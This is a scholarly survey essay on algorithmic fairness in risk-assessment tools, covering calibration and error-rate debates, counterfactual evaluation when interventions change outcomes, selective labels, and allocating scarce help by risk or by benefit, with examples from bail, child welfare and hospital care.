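*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction but reserves "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for the rules that allocate goods. An allocation rule is just if it follows a well-justified principle, such as equality, desert, need or efficiency. In the paper's example, a university department predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure of how often others cite their work. The department might interview the applicants in the top 10% because they deserve it, or offer career support to the staff in the bottom 10% because they need it. The principle depends on the purpose, but the prediction must meet the same standard in both cases.

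Error fairness, as Kuppler and colleagues define it, requires that a model's errors be unrelated to any characteristic of the people it scores, whether or not that characteristic is recorded. A model that is systematically wrong about left-handed people is unfair by this standard, although no law protects them. Kuppler and colleagues reason that because an institution may be the only source of a good, its errors can create a new disadvantaged group.

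They admit that nobody can check unrecorded characteristics and that perfect error fairness may be impossible. Even ideal probabilities fail the strict definition. A correct estimate of 10% will be off by either 10 or 90 percentage points, because the person either has the outcome or does not, while a correct estimate of 50% will always be off by 50. The size of the error therefore depends on whatever determines the risk. A workable version would require only that the errors average zero for people with any given set of recorded characteristics, which amounts to calibration for many groups at once. Their proposed check comes close to measuring this, since it uses regression to test whether recorded characteristics predict the errors.

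Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) give the clearest defence of the whole-system view in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*. They argue that a prediction affects people only through a decision rule, so fairness belongs to the prediction and the rule together. A bank that earns α if a customer repays, loses β if the customer defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere should lend when the chance of repayment is above (β + γ)/(α + β). With α = $10, β = $40 and γ = 0, the threshold is 80%. If the bank raises its interest rate until α = $40, the threshold falls to 50%. Each applicant's estimate may stay the same, but the bank lends to different people and each group's error rates change, so a system that was fair at the old threshold may be unfair at the new one.

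Scantamburlo and colleagues give the decision-maker and the modeller separate duties. The decision-maker chooses the outcome, the groups to compare and the measure of fairness. The modeller supplies probabilities, checks their calibration in each group and reports how each group's scores are distributed. A yes-or-no prediction alone is of little use to the decision-maker because it depends on a threshold that may not suit the decision.

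### One score for jail and for a ride

The two views can be compared using a single calibrated score for the risk of missing a court date. The invented figures below show what would happen if the court neither jailed anyone nor gave anyone transport.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 people, 20 miss court | 600 people, 60 miss court |
| 30% | 400 people, 120 miss court | 300 people, 90 miss court |
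| 60% | 400 people, 240 miss court | 100 people, 60 miss court |

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains how the harms of errors determine a threshold. If correct decisions do no harm, the threshold is the harm of a wrong flag divided by the combined harm of a wrong flag and a missed case. A court that considers needless jail as bad as a missed court date would jail people whose risk is above 50%, which here means everyone with a score of 60%. If it considered needless jail four times as bad, the threshold would be 80% and nobody in the table would go to jail. For rides, if a missed court date is four times as bad as a wasted ride, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and everyone with a score of 30% or 60% gets an offer.

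The court jails 26% of the people in Group A who would have come to court (160 of 620) and 5% of those in Group B (40 of 790). The transport programme leaves out 5% of the people in Group A who would miss court (20 of 380) and 29% of those in Group B (60 of 210). Group A has more reason to complain about the jailing and Group B about the transport, although both decisions use the same scores.

A supporter of the two-stage view would call the prediction fair in both cases and look for any unfairness in the decisions. A supporter of the whole-system view would judge two systems, one that jails people and one that gives them rides to court. So far the difference is mostly in wording, since both would look at the same figures and neither would ask the engineer to change the score.

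The difference matters more if the score is wrong. Suppose that only 45% of the Group A people with a score of 60% would miss court. The error harms Group A when the court uses the score to jail people, because 55% of those jailed from Group A would have come to court anyway, compared with 40% from Group B. But the same error helps Group A if the transport programme has few places and fills them in order of score, because people from Group A are placed ahead of people from Group B who are more likely to miss court.

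An engineer who doesn't know how a score will be used can discover that it is systematically wrong about a group, but not whether the error works against that group. Predictive fairness therefore depends on purpose if it means freedom from bias *against* a group, but not if it means freedom from systematic error. In *Just Machines*, Castro allows that predictions might be fair or unfair in themselves, but argues that a fair prediction would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair decision.

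### The dispute over equal error rates

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers A or B in two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. But the false positive rate, which is the share of A papers that got a B, is 10% in Section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

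Filbert, who deserved an A, got a B in Section 2. Long says that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. If a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain about the rate, so it is not unfair. But Long thinks calibration matters. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, a court that jailed everyone with an 8 would in effect be using a lower threshold for Black defendants.

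The premise about Filbert works because moving him to another section leaves his paper unchanged. Defendants are different, since the police may have stopped them more often because of their race or neighbourhood, which may have raised their scores. A defendant could reasonably wish to have belonged to a group that the police leave alone. Long would treat this as a fault in the arrest data and correct it there instead of equalizing error rates. That is a good answer if a correction is possible, but nobody has a full record of the crimes that police missed.

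Long also applies the standard to a hypothetical supportive intervention, in which officials give cash to people with high COMPAS scores. Black defendants have a higher base rate of rearrest, so equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them, and fewer would get the money. This is a strong objection to equal false positive rates as a universal standard. Someone who chooses measures by purpose can reply that the relevant measure is the false negative rate when flagged people receive help. But this reply has limited force, because matching false negative rates in the transport example would require the programme to offer rides to some people in Group B with a score of 10% and refuse them to people in Group A with the same score.

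Brian Hedden's 2021 paper *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* reaches a similar conclusion with an example about coins. Each person gets a coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes into one of two rooms. A forecaster uses that chance as the score and predicts heads whenever it is above 50%. Suppose the first room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while the second has ten at 60% and ten at 40%. The expected number of heads is ten in each room, but the expected false positive rate is 10% in the first and 40% in the second, and precision is 90% in the first and 60% in the second. The forecaster has treated both rooms alike and could not have done better. Hedden concludes that, of the statistical measures he considers, only calibration can be a requirement of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his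 reason is that without calibration the same score would have "different evidential import" for different groups.

In a 2025 reply, which the encyclopedia also describes, Hu denies that calibration guarantees this. A score may be calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, but unless prediction is perfect, there will be some other group for which it is not. For instance, among people whose coins had a 60% chance of heads, those whose coins landed heads form such a group. A defender of calibration can exclude this group because nobody could have identified it before the toss, but someone still has to decide which of the groups the forecaster could have identified matter.

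Deborah Hellman makes the main argument on the other side in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equally accurate scores concern what officials should believe, whereas fairness concerns how they should treat people. Every threshold trades wrong flags against missed cases, and if the ratio between the two differs between groups, the institution may be giving less weight to one group's interests. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness, not as proof. Babic and Johnson King took a similar position in 2025, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They think fairness requires an institution to care equally about each group, and they count unequal ratios as prima facie evidence that it does not.

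In the example with court dates, the court uses one threshold for everyone and gives each error the same weight. It needlessly jails 160 people in Group A and releases 140 who fail to appear. In Group B, it needlessly jails 40 and releases 150 who fail to appear. The ratios differ because more people in Group A have high scores, so it would be misleading to treat them as evidence that the court cares little about needlessly jailing people from Group A.

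Hellman's starting point still holds despite this problem, because Long also looks at how the score is used when deciding which errors matter. Long accepts that needless detention may do more damage where it is common, because it weakens a whole community, and that this would justify a higher threshold for the affected group. Giving a neighbourhood too many rides does no comparable damage. Calibration can be checked without knowing what a score is for, but anyone who argues that a gap in error rates is unjust has to explain what the errors do to people.

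### What justifies treating people differently

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, rework the grading example so that the groups are religious. The teacher gives 300 Buddhist students a B and three an A, and gives 300 Muslim students an A and three a B. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct. But only two of the 102 Buddhist students who deserved an A got one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslim students who did. Few people would deny that the other 100 Buddhists have a complaint as a group. Long's example used course sections, which nobody cares about outside the course. Loi and colleagues think this difference matters, and their principle applies only to groups that are important in social life.

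The principle requires that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment have the same prospects, regardless of their group. Write J for what justifies the inequality, U for the benefit or harm people get, and g and g′ for any two groups. The requirement is then:

E(U | g, J) = E(U | g′, J)

The statistical measure that the principle requires depends on J, what justifies an inequality, and U, the benefit or harm people receive. Loi and colleagues take the example of a city that gives cash to keep children in school. The benefit is the cash, and it is justified because the child would otherwise drop out. Children who would drop out without the cash must therefore have the same chance of getting it in every group, and so must children who would stay in school anyway, which means equal error rates. Their other example is a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars if they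 are likely enough to drive safely. Loi and colleagues argue that in this case the outcome benefits or harms people, and the company's decision justifies the inequality. The principle then requires that drivers who get the same decision have the same chance of a good outcome in every group. In many other cases, the principle requires neither measure.

If a ride is justified because the person would otherwise miss court, the transport programme needs equal error rates. If jail is justified for the same reason, the court needs them too. The same fairness measure can therefore apply to both a supportive and a burdensome intervention. The purpose matters because it helps determine J and U, not because it makes the intervention helpful or harmful.

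But a court might say that jailing people is justified by the evidence it has when it decides, not by what they would have done. J is then the score. A single threshold treats people with equal scores equally, so it satisfies the principle even when error rates differ. This is close to Long's position. Long therefore seems to disagree with Loi and colleagues about whether unequal treatment must be justified by the facts about people or by the best available evidence about them. This old ethical question arises for predictions only because institutions act on them.

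It is also doubtful that anyone deserves jail for something they have not yet done. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) argue in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* that measures based on equality of opportunity suit only goods that people should get according to desert, not goods that should go to everyone equally, to people below some minimum, or first to the worst off. An office that supports jobseekers in the greatest hardship would have to check whether the support reaches them, which equal error rates might not show.

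### Predictive justice

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, take a position between the two main views. They think that predictive models have moral standards separate from those for decisions, but that these standards depend on the society that uses the model. A model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. People who endorse such a model help to sustain the injustice that produced it. The wrong is greater if the poor performance was avoidable, and if the organisation endorsing the model is powerful.

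This explains why Hedden's coins seem harmless. There is no history of injustice between the rooms, nothing is at stake, and the gap in error rates is a statistical accident. Lazar and Stone say the example starts to seem less fair if the rounds are repeated and people win or lose something each time.

Lazar and Stone give several reasons for judging the model separately from the decisions. An institution that justifies a decision by citing a prediction would be arguing in a circle if it also used the decision to justify the prediction. Engineers who adjust predictions to produce what they regard as a just society may also bypass the people with the authority to decide. Lazar and Stone therefore recommend testing a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and letting the people with that authority choose the threshold.

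Which thresholds are reasonable depends on the use. A county might consider thresholds of 80% to 95% for jail and 10% to 30% for rides, and a model could perform equally well for two groups in one range but badly for one of them in the other. The engineer therefore needs to know what kind of decision the model will be used for, though not the exact decision. The familiar error rates also contain value judgments, as the 2026 paper *Fairness vs Performance* explains, so anyone who judges a model by one of them is making assumptions about how harmful its errors are.

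### The hospital algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tests the two-stage view on a commercial risk tool that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The tool predicted what each patient's care would cost. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so it forecast cost about equally well for both groups. But the Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients with scores in the top 3%, who qualified for the extra care automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

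The reason was that about $1,800 less a year was spent on care for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. In a simulated selection where Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick, Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% of those who qualified automatically.

Kuppler and colleagues call the mistake "operationalization bias", though they discuss it in terms of poor and wealthy patients. A hospital wants to allocate care by need, which it can't observe directly, so it uses spending as a stand-in. A model can then predict spending without any bias and still result in an unjust allocation. Beigang's framework leads to the same diagnosis, because it requires institutions to base decisions on a property that is appropriate for the good being allocated. Its assumption of perfect predictions also helps show that inaccuracy was not the fault,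 because even a perfect forecast of cost would have left the Black patients just as badly off.

A defender of the two-stage view can therefore say that the tool predicted the wrong outcome, and that the fairness of a prediction can still be judged separately from the fairness of a decision. This is mostly right, but purpose then has to guide the choice of what to predict, which the simple version of the view doesn't allow. The hospitals could have set a lower threshold for Black patients, but within each group the score would still have ranked expensive patients ahead of sick ones, so predicting a different outcome was the better remedy. When the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's records, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted cost and 26.7% in the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

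The cost score was unfair because it was used to choose patients for care. An insurer that used it only to estimate how much money to set aside for next year's bills would have had the right forecast. Once an institution has settled on the outcome it needs to predict, an engineer can check for systematic errors without knowing much more about the decision. But a certificate of fairness is of little use unless it includes the outcome and the reason that outcome suits the decision.

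Courts face the same problem with missed court dates. Their records may not show whether a defendant fled the state or had no money for the bus. A judge considering jail needs to know who is likely to flee, and an office that gives out bus passes needs to know who has no way of getting to court. Neither can learn this from a score that predicts missed court dates in general, however well calibrated.

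## Measuring fairness when the intervention changes the outcome

Even an institution that predicts the right outcome can't judge its score from outcomes alone, because it acts on the people it flags. Suppose a court flags a defendant as likely to miss a hearing and gives her a bus pass, and she attends. The flag may have been correct and the pass may have worked, but the records show a false positive.

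### How past help distorts the error rates

In an invented county, Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and 400 in each group would reoffend without help. In each group, a risk tool flags 240 of those 400 and 60 of the other 600. In the past, the county helped people in Group A, which kept 100 of the 400 from reoffending. The tool had flagged 80 of those 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
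| Reoffended, flagged | 240 − 80 = 160 | 240 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 160 − 20 = 140 | 160 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 60 + 80 = 140 | 60 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 540 + 20 = 560 | 540 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 140/700 = 20% | 60/600 = 10% |
| Recorded recall | 160/300 = 53% | 240/400 = 60% |
| Recorded precision | 160/300 = 53% | 240/300 = 80% |

The tool looks worse for Group A on all three measures only because the county's help worked. Judged by untreated risk, it has a false positive rate of 10%, recall of 60% and precision of 80% in both groups.

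Auditors who act on the recorded figures would be correcting a difference that the tool did not create, and they could do harm. An auditor worried about false positives might cancel half of Group A's flags at random, which would bring its recorded rate down to 10%. The tool would then find only 120 of the 400 people in Group A who need help, compared with 240 in Group B. An auditor who followed the fairness tree would look at recall instead and ask for more flags in Group A.

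### Counterfactual error rates

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) propose comparing each prediction with what would have happened under a baseline decision, usually not intervening. The counterfactual false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would not have the outcome even without the intervention, or P(flag | Y(0) = 0). Counterfactual recall is P(flag | Y(0) = 1), and counterfactual precision is P(Y(0) = 1 | flag). A score of 30% is calibrated in this sense if 30% of the people who get it would have the outcome without the intervention.

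Nobody can observe Y(0) for a person who received the intervention, so it takes three assumptions to estimate these rates from records:

- Consistency: each recorded outcome is the one that goes with the decision the person got, and one person's intervention does not affect anyone else's outcome.
- Exchangeability: the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the untreated outcome.
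- Positivity: everybody had some chance of not receiving the intervention.

To make the estimate, an analyst can fit a model to the people who received no intervention and use it to predict everyone's untreated outcome. Alternatively, the analyst can count only those people, giving more weight to the ones who were likely to receive the intervention. Coston and colleagues combine the two methods in a "doubly robust" estimator. It starts with the model's prediction for everyone. For each person who received no intervention, it then adds the model's error divided by that person's probability of not receiving it.

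For example, suppose a county investigates six of eight similar families. Someone reports one of the other two again, so the best estimate of the untreated risk is 50%. The model wrongly puts it at 30%, so its eight predictions add up to 2.4. Its errors for the two families without an investigation are +0.7 and −0.3, which add up to 0.4. Each family had a one in four chance of no investigation, so the estimator gives these errors a weight of four, which makes the correction 1.6. Adding this to the predictions gives 4.0 out of eight families, or 50%. If the model had been right and the weight wrong, the errors would have been +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out whatever the weight. The estimator therefore works if either the model or the weights are correct.

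### The Allegheny County test

Coston and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. The intervention was an investigation, and the outcome was another call about the family within six months. The county's own tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but they could not use that outcome because the county only removes children after investigating.

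The ordinary model was trained on all the calls, and the counterfactual model on only the calls that staff had not investigated. The ordinary model performed better when both were evaluated against recorded outcomes, but the two performed equally well on the calls that were not investigated. The counterfactual model performed better in the doubly robust evaluation, which showed that the ordinary model underestimated the risk for families whom an investigation had helped.

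The choice of evaluation also changed the conclusion about racial fairness. The counterfactual model appeared poorly calibrated across Black and white families when evaluated on recorded outcomes, because staff had investigated Black families more often and the investigations had lowered the number of repeat calls. The same model was well calibrated for both groups in the doubly robust evaluation.

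This evaluation relies on the same assumptions as the model that scored better, so Coston and colleagues also looked at what social workers later did. If about half of all calls led to an investigation, as they did at the time, the ordinary model would have missed nearly half of the cases in which the county later removed a child. The counterfactual model would have identified 73% of all removal cases. This evidence is more independent, but it measures agreement with social workers' judgments, which may be biased. A repeat call is also an imperfect sign of harm to a child, because it depends on who is watching the family.

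### Equalizing the counterfactual rates

Coston and colleagues proved that equal recorded error rates guarantee equal counterfactual rates only if the effects of past interventions balance out between the groups. They simulated two groups with the same untreated risk and an intervention that cut that risk by 90%. The intervention reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. Before any adjustment, people who would have the outcome without help had an average score of 0.50 in both groups. A standard adjustment equalized the recorded error rates but lowered these averages to 0.42 in the group that had received more help and 0.36 in the group that had received less, making it harder for that group to get help.

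*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives another example, of a school district where 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Of those students, 60% in the minority and 40% in the majority already have one. A tool has equal recorded error rates, flagging 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass in both groups. If tutoring always works, the students who would have failed without their tutor pass, so the tool flags only 10% of them. It therefore flags 38% of the minority students who need a tutor (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80%) and 52% of the majority students who do. If the district then gave tutors only to flagged students, the share of minority students in need who have one would fall from 60% to 38%.

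Mishler and colleagues recommend counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal counterfactual false positive rates and equal counterfactual false negative rates across groups. Their method randomly changes some of an existing tool's yes-or-no flags, with a probability that depends only on the person's group and original flag. An optimization procedure finds the probabilities that bring the groups' rates within a chosen distance of each other while adding as few errors as possible.

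They tested it on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants in Broward County, with release as the baseline.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual false positive rate, before | 43% | 24% |
| Counterfactual false positive rate, after | 39% | 42% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, before | 30% | 53% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, after | 36% | 41% |

The method changed 9% of Black defendants' high-risk labels to low, and 23% of white defendants' low-risk labels to high. The overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. Before these changes, the error rates were close to those ProPublica calculated from recorded outcomes, so adjusting for detention did not remove the racial gap. But that adjustment used only four variables (gender, age, number of earlier crimes and seriousness of the charge), and Mishler and colleagues present the results as an illustration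 of the method, not as a finding about COMPAS.

A court probably should not want this result. The method narrowed the gap in false positive rates mostly by wrongly labelling more white defendants as high risk. If the label leads to jail, this is levelling down, and the people harmed are chosen at random. The method can also give useless answers. On the Allegheny County data, when Mishler and colleagues counted one kind of error as more than about twice as bad as the other, it equalized error rates by flagging either nearly everyone or nearly no one.

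Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a more general objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that a decision rule that meets a standard like this one is almost always worse than some rule that ignores the standard, for everyone with preferences of a broad and common kind. A college that had to satisfy counterfactual equalized odds would typically have fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had without that requirement. Part of the reason is that setting a separate threshold for each group can usually equalize one error rate but not two. To equalize both, the college has to pass over some stronger applicants for weaker ones in the same group, which is similar to the effect of the random changes to COMPAS.

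This is a good reason not to demand that both rates be equal when only one kind of error wrongs anyone. It is less persuasive against people who think defendants are owed an equal chance of avoiding needless jail, because the proof applies only to people who care about totals, such as the number of graduates and the number from each group.

### Principal fairness

Two people with the same untreated outcome may still respond differently to the intervention. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, therefore compare people who would respond alike. They sort defendants into four types by what each would do if released and if detained. A decision rule has principal fairness if, within each type, the chance of detention is the same for every group. In their example, it is:

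| Type | New crime if released | New crime if detained | Detained in Group A | Detained in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Safe | No | No | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The same decisions fail counterfactual equalized odds. Of the people who would commit a crime if released, the court detains 66% in Group A (190 of 290) and 62% in Group B (160 of 260), because Group A has more people of the dangerous type.

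If the predicted outcome is impossible in jail, the dangerous and backlash types are empty and the two standards agree. They disagree more often when the intervention is supportive. Suppose a job programme reaches 60% of the people in each group who would reoffend without it. In one group it mostly reaches people whom a job would stop from reoffending, and in the other it mostly reaches people who would reoffend anyway. Counterfactual recall is equal, but the second group benefits much less, so principal fairness would count this as unfair.

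But principal fairness only compares groups and does not require sensible decisions. In the table, the court detains half of the people who would commit a crime only if detained, and it could detain every safe person in both groups without violating principal fairness.

The types also cannot be observed, since nobody is both released and detained. To estimate how many people belong to each type, Imai and Jiang assume that the records contain everything that influenced the decision and that detention never causes a crime. The second assumption rules out the backlash type, so an analyst who makes it cannot find the harm that most worried Barabas and colleagues. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applies the standard to a trial of the PSA by checking whether judges who see the scores treat people of the same type more equally.

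### Outcomes missing because of detention

When a court jails somebody before trial, it usually doesn't learn whether that person would have come to court or been arrested again. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can greatly distort a tool's measured error rate. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 560 of them have no new arrest. A tool had flagged 112 of those 560 as high risk, so its false positive rate appears to be 20%. It had also flagged 200 of the 300 people who were jailed. If none of those 200 would have had a new arrest and the other 100 all would have, the true rate is 312/760, or 41%. In the opposite case it is 112/660, or 17%. A measured gap of ten points between two racial groups could easily result from the missing outcomes alone, or the true gap could be larger.

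Analysts often assume, as in the New York bail simulation, that people in jail would have behaved like released people with similar records, but judges may have seen things that the records leave out. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, instead set limits on how far jailed and released people with similar records could differ, and calculate the resulting range of error rates. In the example, an analyst might assume that 40% to 60% of the flagged people in jail would have had a new arrest, and 10% to 30% of the unflagged people in jail. The false positive rate must then be between 26% and 31%.

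Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank, which does not know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The bank's credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how much applicants without loans would have to differ from those with loans for this gap in accuracy to disappear. The bank would still have to judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

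Bail cases in New York City provide further evidence because they are assigned to judges almost at random, and the most lenient judges' cases show what would happen if nearly everyone were released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extrapolated from the differences between judges to estimate how an algorithm treats people with the same potential for misconduct. Although the algorithm had no data on race, it recommended release for white defendants at a rate eight percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential. This gap explained 77% of the total racial difference in its recommendations. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), the same three economists used the method to build algorithms without this gap. These algorithms also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the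 missing outcomes of defendants who had been detained.

Another recent approach looks for conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a test of whether an existing algorithm could be the best available compromise between accuracy and fairness. If the algorithm fails, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, without any assumption about how the court chose whom to release. That would be valuable in a lawsuit over whether a less discriminatory tool exists. But this result measures fairness by statistical parity, which depends only on how many people the tool flags and not on their outcomes. The missing outcomes still matter when fairness is measured by error rates. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*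 (2026) discusses filling them in with a second predictive model, but the accuracy of the audit then depends on the accuracy of that model.

### Outdated risk estimates

Risk estimates can also become wrong when services improve. Coston and colleagues point out that a tool reflects the risk people faced under the policies in force when its data were collected. Suppose that 30% of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and that the court's new text message reminders have cut the figure to 20%. If the court jails people whose estimated risk is above 25%, it will jail everyone with that score because the tool still puts their risk at 30%.

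The error can differ between groups. If reminders work best for people with a steady phone number, the new risk might be 15% in one group and 25% in another. A score that was calibrated for both groups before the reminders would then overstate the risk by 15 points in the first group and 5 points in the second.

Refitting the tool to newer records works for reminders because every defendant now gets them, but it can fail when the score decides who gets the service. If a job programme keeps its participants out of trouble, a tool refitted to the new records will rate similar people as low risk, and they will not be offered places. The developer needs to include the effect of services that everyone will keep receiving and exclude the effect of the service that the score triggers.

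### Self-fulfilling risk scores

Effective help makes correct flags look wrong by preventing the predicted outcome, but a harmful intervention can cause that outcome and make a wrong flag look correct. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old whose first arrest is on a drug charge. Because his risk score is high, the judge rules out probation and sends him to prison for five years. A cellmate extorts money from him, so he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who owed the gang money. Anyone checking the tool would count his high score as a correct prediction, even though his time in prison led to the killing.

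They also give the example of judges who were especially likely to imprison people with blue hair. In an illustration with invented numbers, 500 of 1,000 offenders have blue hair and go to prison, and the other 500 get probation. Each offender has a 30% chance of reoffending if given probation and a 50% chance if imprisoned. A tool that flags blue hair will have a recorded recall of 62.5% (250 of 400) and a false positive rate of 42% (250 of 600), so it seems to predict reoffending better than chance. Measured against what everyone would do on probation, both rates are 50%, no better than chance.

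A risk score can be self-fulfilling only if it influences the sentence and prison increases reoffending. The trial judge claimed that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that the court should have asked whether it would have been the same if his scores had been low. For evidence that prison increases reoffending, they rely on studies from 2017 or earlier. Many of these studies compare prisoners with similar people who got other sentences, so they may miss differences between the two groups that the judges saw.

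They want developers to provide a separate prediction for each possible sentence, so that a judge can see whether prison is likely to raise the risk. They do not call for withdrawing tools in the meantime, because a judge's hunch can also be self-fulfilling and is harder to examine.

### How far the assumptions can be checked

All these corrections replace a recorded number with an estimate that may be wrong. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of exchangeability cannot be tested. It is fairly plausible in Allegheny County, where the data include the hotline workers' own ratings of risk and danger, but much less plausible for the COMPAS data, which contain only four facts about each defendant.

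Positivity is easier to check, but it often fails. Mishler and colleagues removed about 20% of the Allegheny County calls because staff were almost certain to investigate them, reasoning that such calls don't need a risk score. But removing them leaves no estimate of how fairly the tool treats some of the families most exposed to investigation. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) points out that many hospitals offer follow-up care to every patient above a fixed score. Reweighting cannot show what would have happened to these patients without it, because no patient above that score goes without the offer.

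Chen and colleagues recommend using data from a randomized trial where one exists. The participants who did not get the intervention show the untreated outcomes, but a trial may have only a few hundred participants. So Chen and colleagues also use the treated participants, after adjusting for their estimated untreated risk and the estimated effect of the intervention. In tests on simulated and real data, this method picked the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated participants alone. The study measured how well a model ranks people, but the method extends to error rates. It should be most useful in fairness audits, where each group is only part of an already small trial.

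Without a trial, an audit may have little reliable evidence to use. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a study of predicting risk under different treatments, mostly checked its models by assuming that its estimates of the treatments' effects were correct. The alternative check was no better because it relied on positivity and exchangeability, neither of which the data supported.

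None of this justifies using the recorded error rates as they stand. That would amount to assuming that the intervention had no effect, which is usually less plausible than exchangeability and, if true, would make the intervention pointless. An auditor can report the recorded rates alongside a range for the counterfactual rates.

### Which baseline

Even perfect data would not settle which decision to treat as the baseline, because that choice depends on what would justify the decision being made. For a child-welfare hotline, the natural question is what would happen without an investigation, and for bail it is what the defendant would do if released. But the baseline cannot always be "no intervention". For college admissions, Nilforoshan and colleagues use admission as the baseline, since a college wants to know which applicants would graduate if it let them in.

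The risk after release also depends on the conditions a judge attaches. Suppose that in both Group A and Group B, 40% of people with a certain score would miss court if released without a ride there. With a free ride, 15% would miss court in Group A and 30% in Group B, where the usual obstacle is childcare. An office deciding who needs a ride should use the 40% figure, and the score is calibrated for that purpose. A judge who could order a ride instead of jail needs to know the risk with the ride. For that decision, the same score overstates the risk by 25 percentage points in Group A and 10 in Group B, so relying on it would be unfair to Group A.

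## Choosing between those at highest risk and those who would benefit most

A court's transport programme with fewer rides than applicants could give its rides to the people most likely to miss court without one, or to the people whose chance of attending would improve most. These are often different people, and accurate estimates of the risk of missing court without a ride are not enough to choose between them. For example, a defendant who has lost her phone and sleeps somewhere new each night may be very likely to miss court with or without a ride.

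Let Y be 1 if a person has the bad outcome and 0 if not. Under the risk rule, a programme accepts people whose untreated risk is above a threshold t:

E[Y(0) | X] > t

Under the benefit rule, it accepts people whose expected improvement is above a threshold:

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

The improvement is the treatment effect with its sign reversed, because a fall in Y is a gain. A programme with a fixed number of places sets t so that the number of people above it equals the number of places. Raji and colleagues say that the usual triage tools follow the risk rule, and they want institutions to choose a rule openly instead of getting one by adopting a tool that somebody else developed.

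### One hundred places

Suppose a programme has 100 places for 200 eligible people, who fall into two equal groups.

| | Bad outcomes without the programme | Bad outcomes with it | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 80% risk | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| 100 people at 50% risk | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The risk rule gives every place to the people at 80% risk and prevents 5 bad outcomes, while the benefit rule gives them all to the people at 50% risk and prevents 20. Either rule leaves one group out entirely. A lottery would give everyone an even chance of a place and prevent 12.5 bad outcomes on average.

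If the programme exists to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible, it should use the benefit rule. Barabas and colleagues argue that risk tools should be used to reduce risk, which also supports the benefit rule, although here that rule would give nothing to the people at highest risk.

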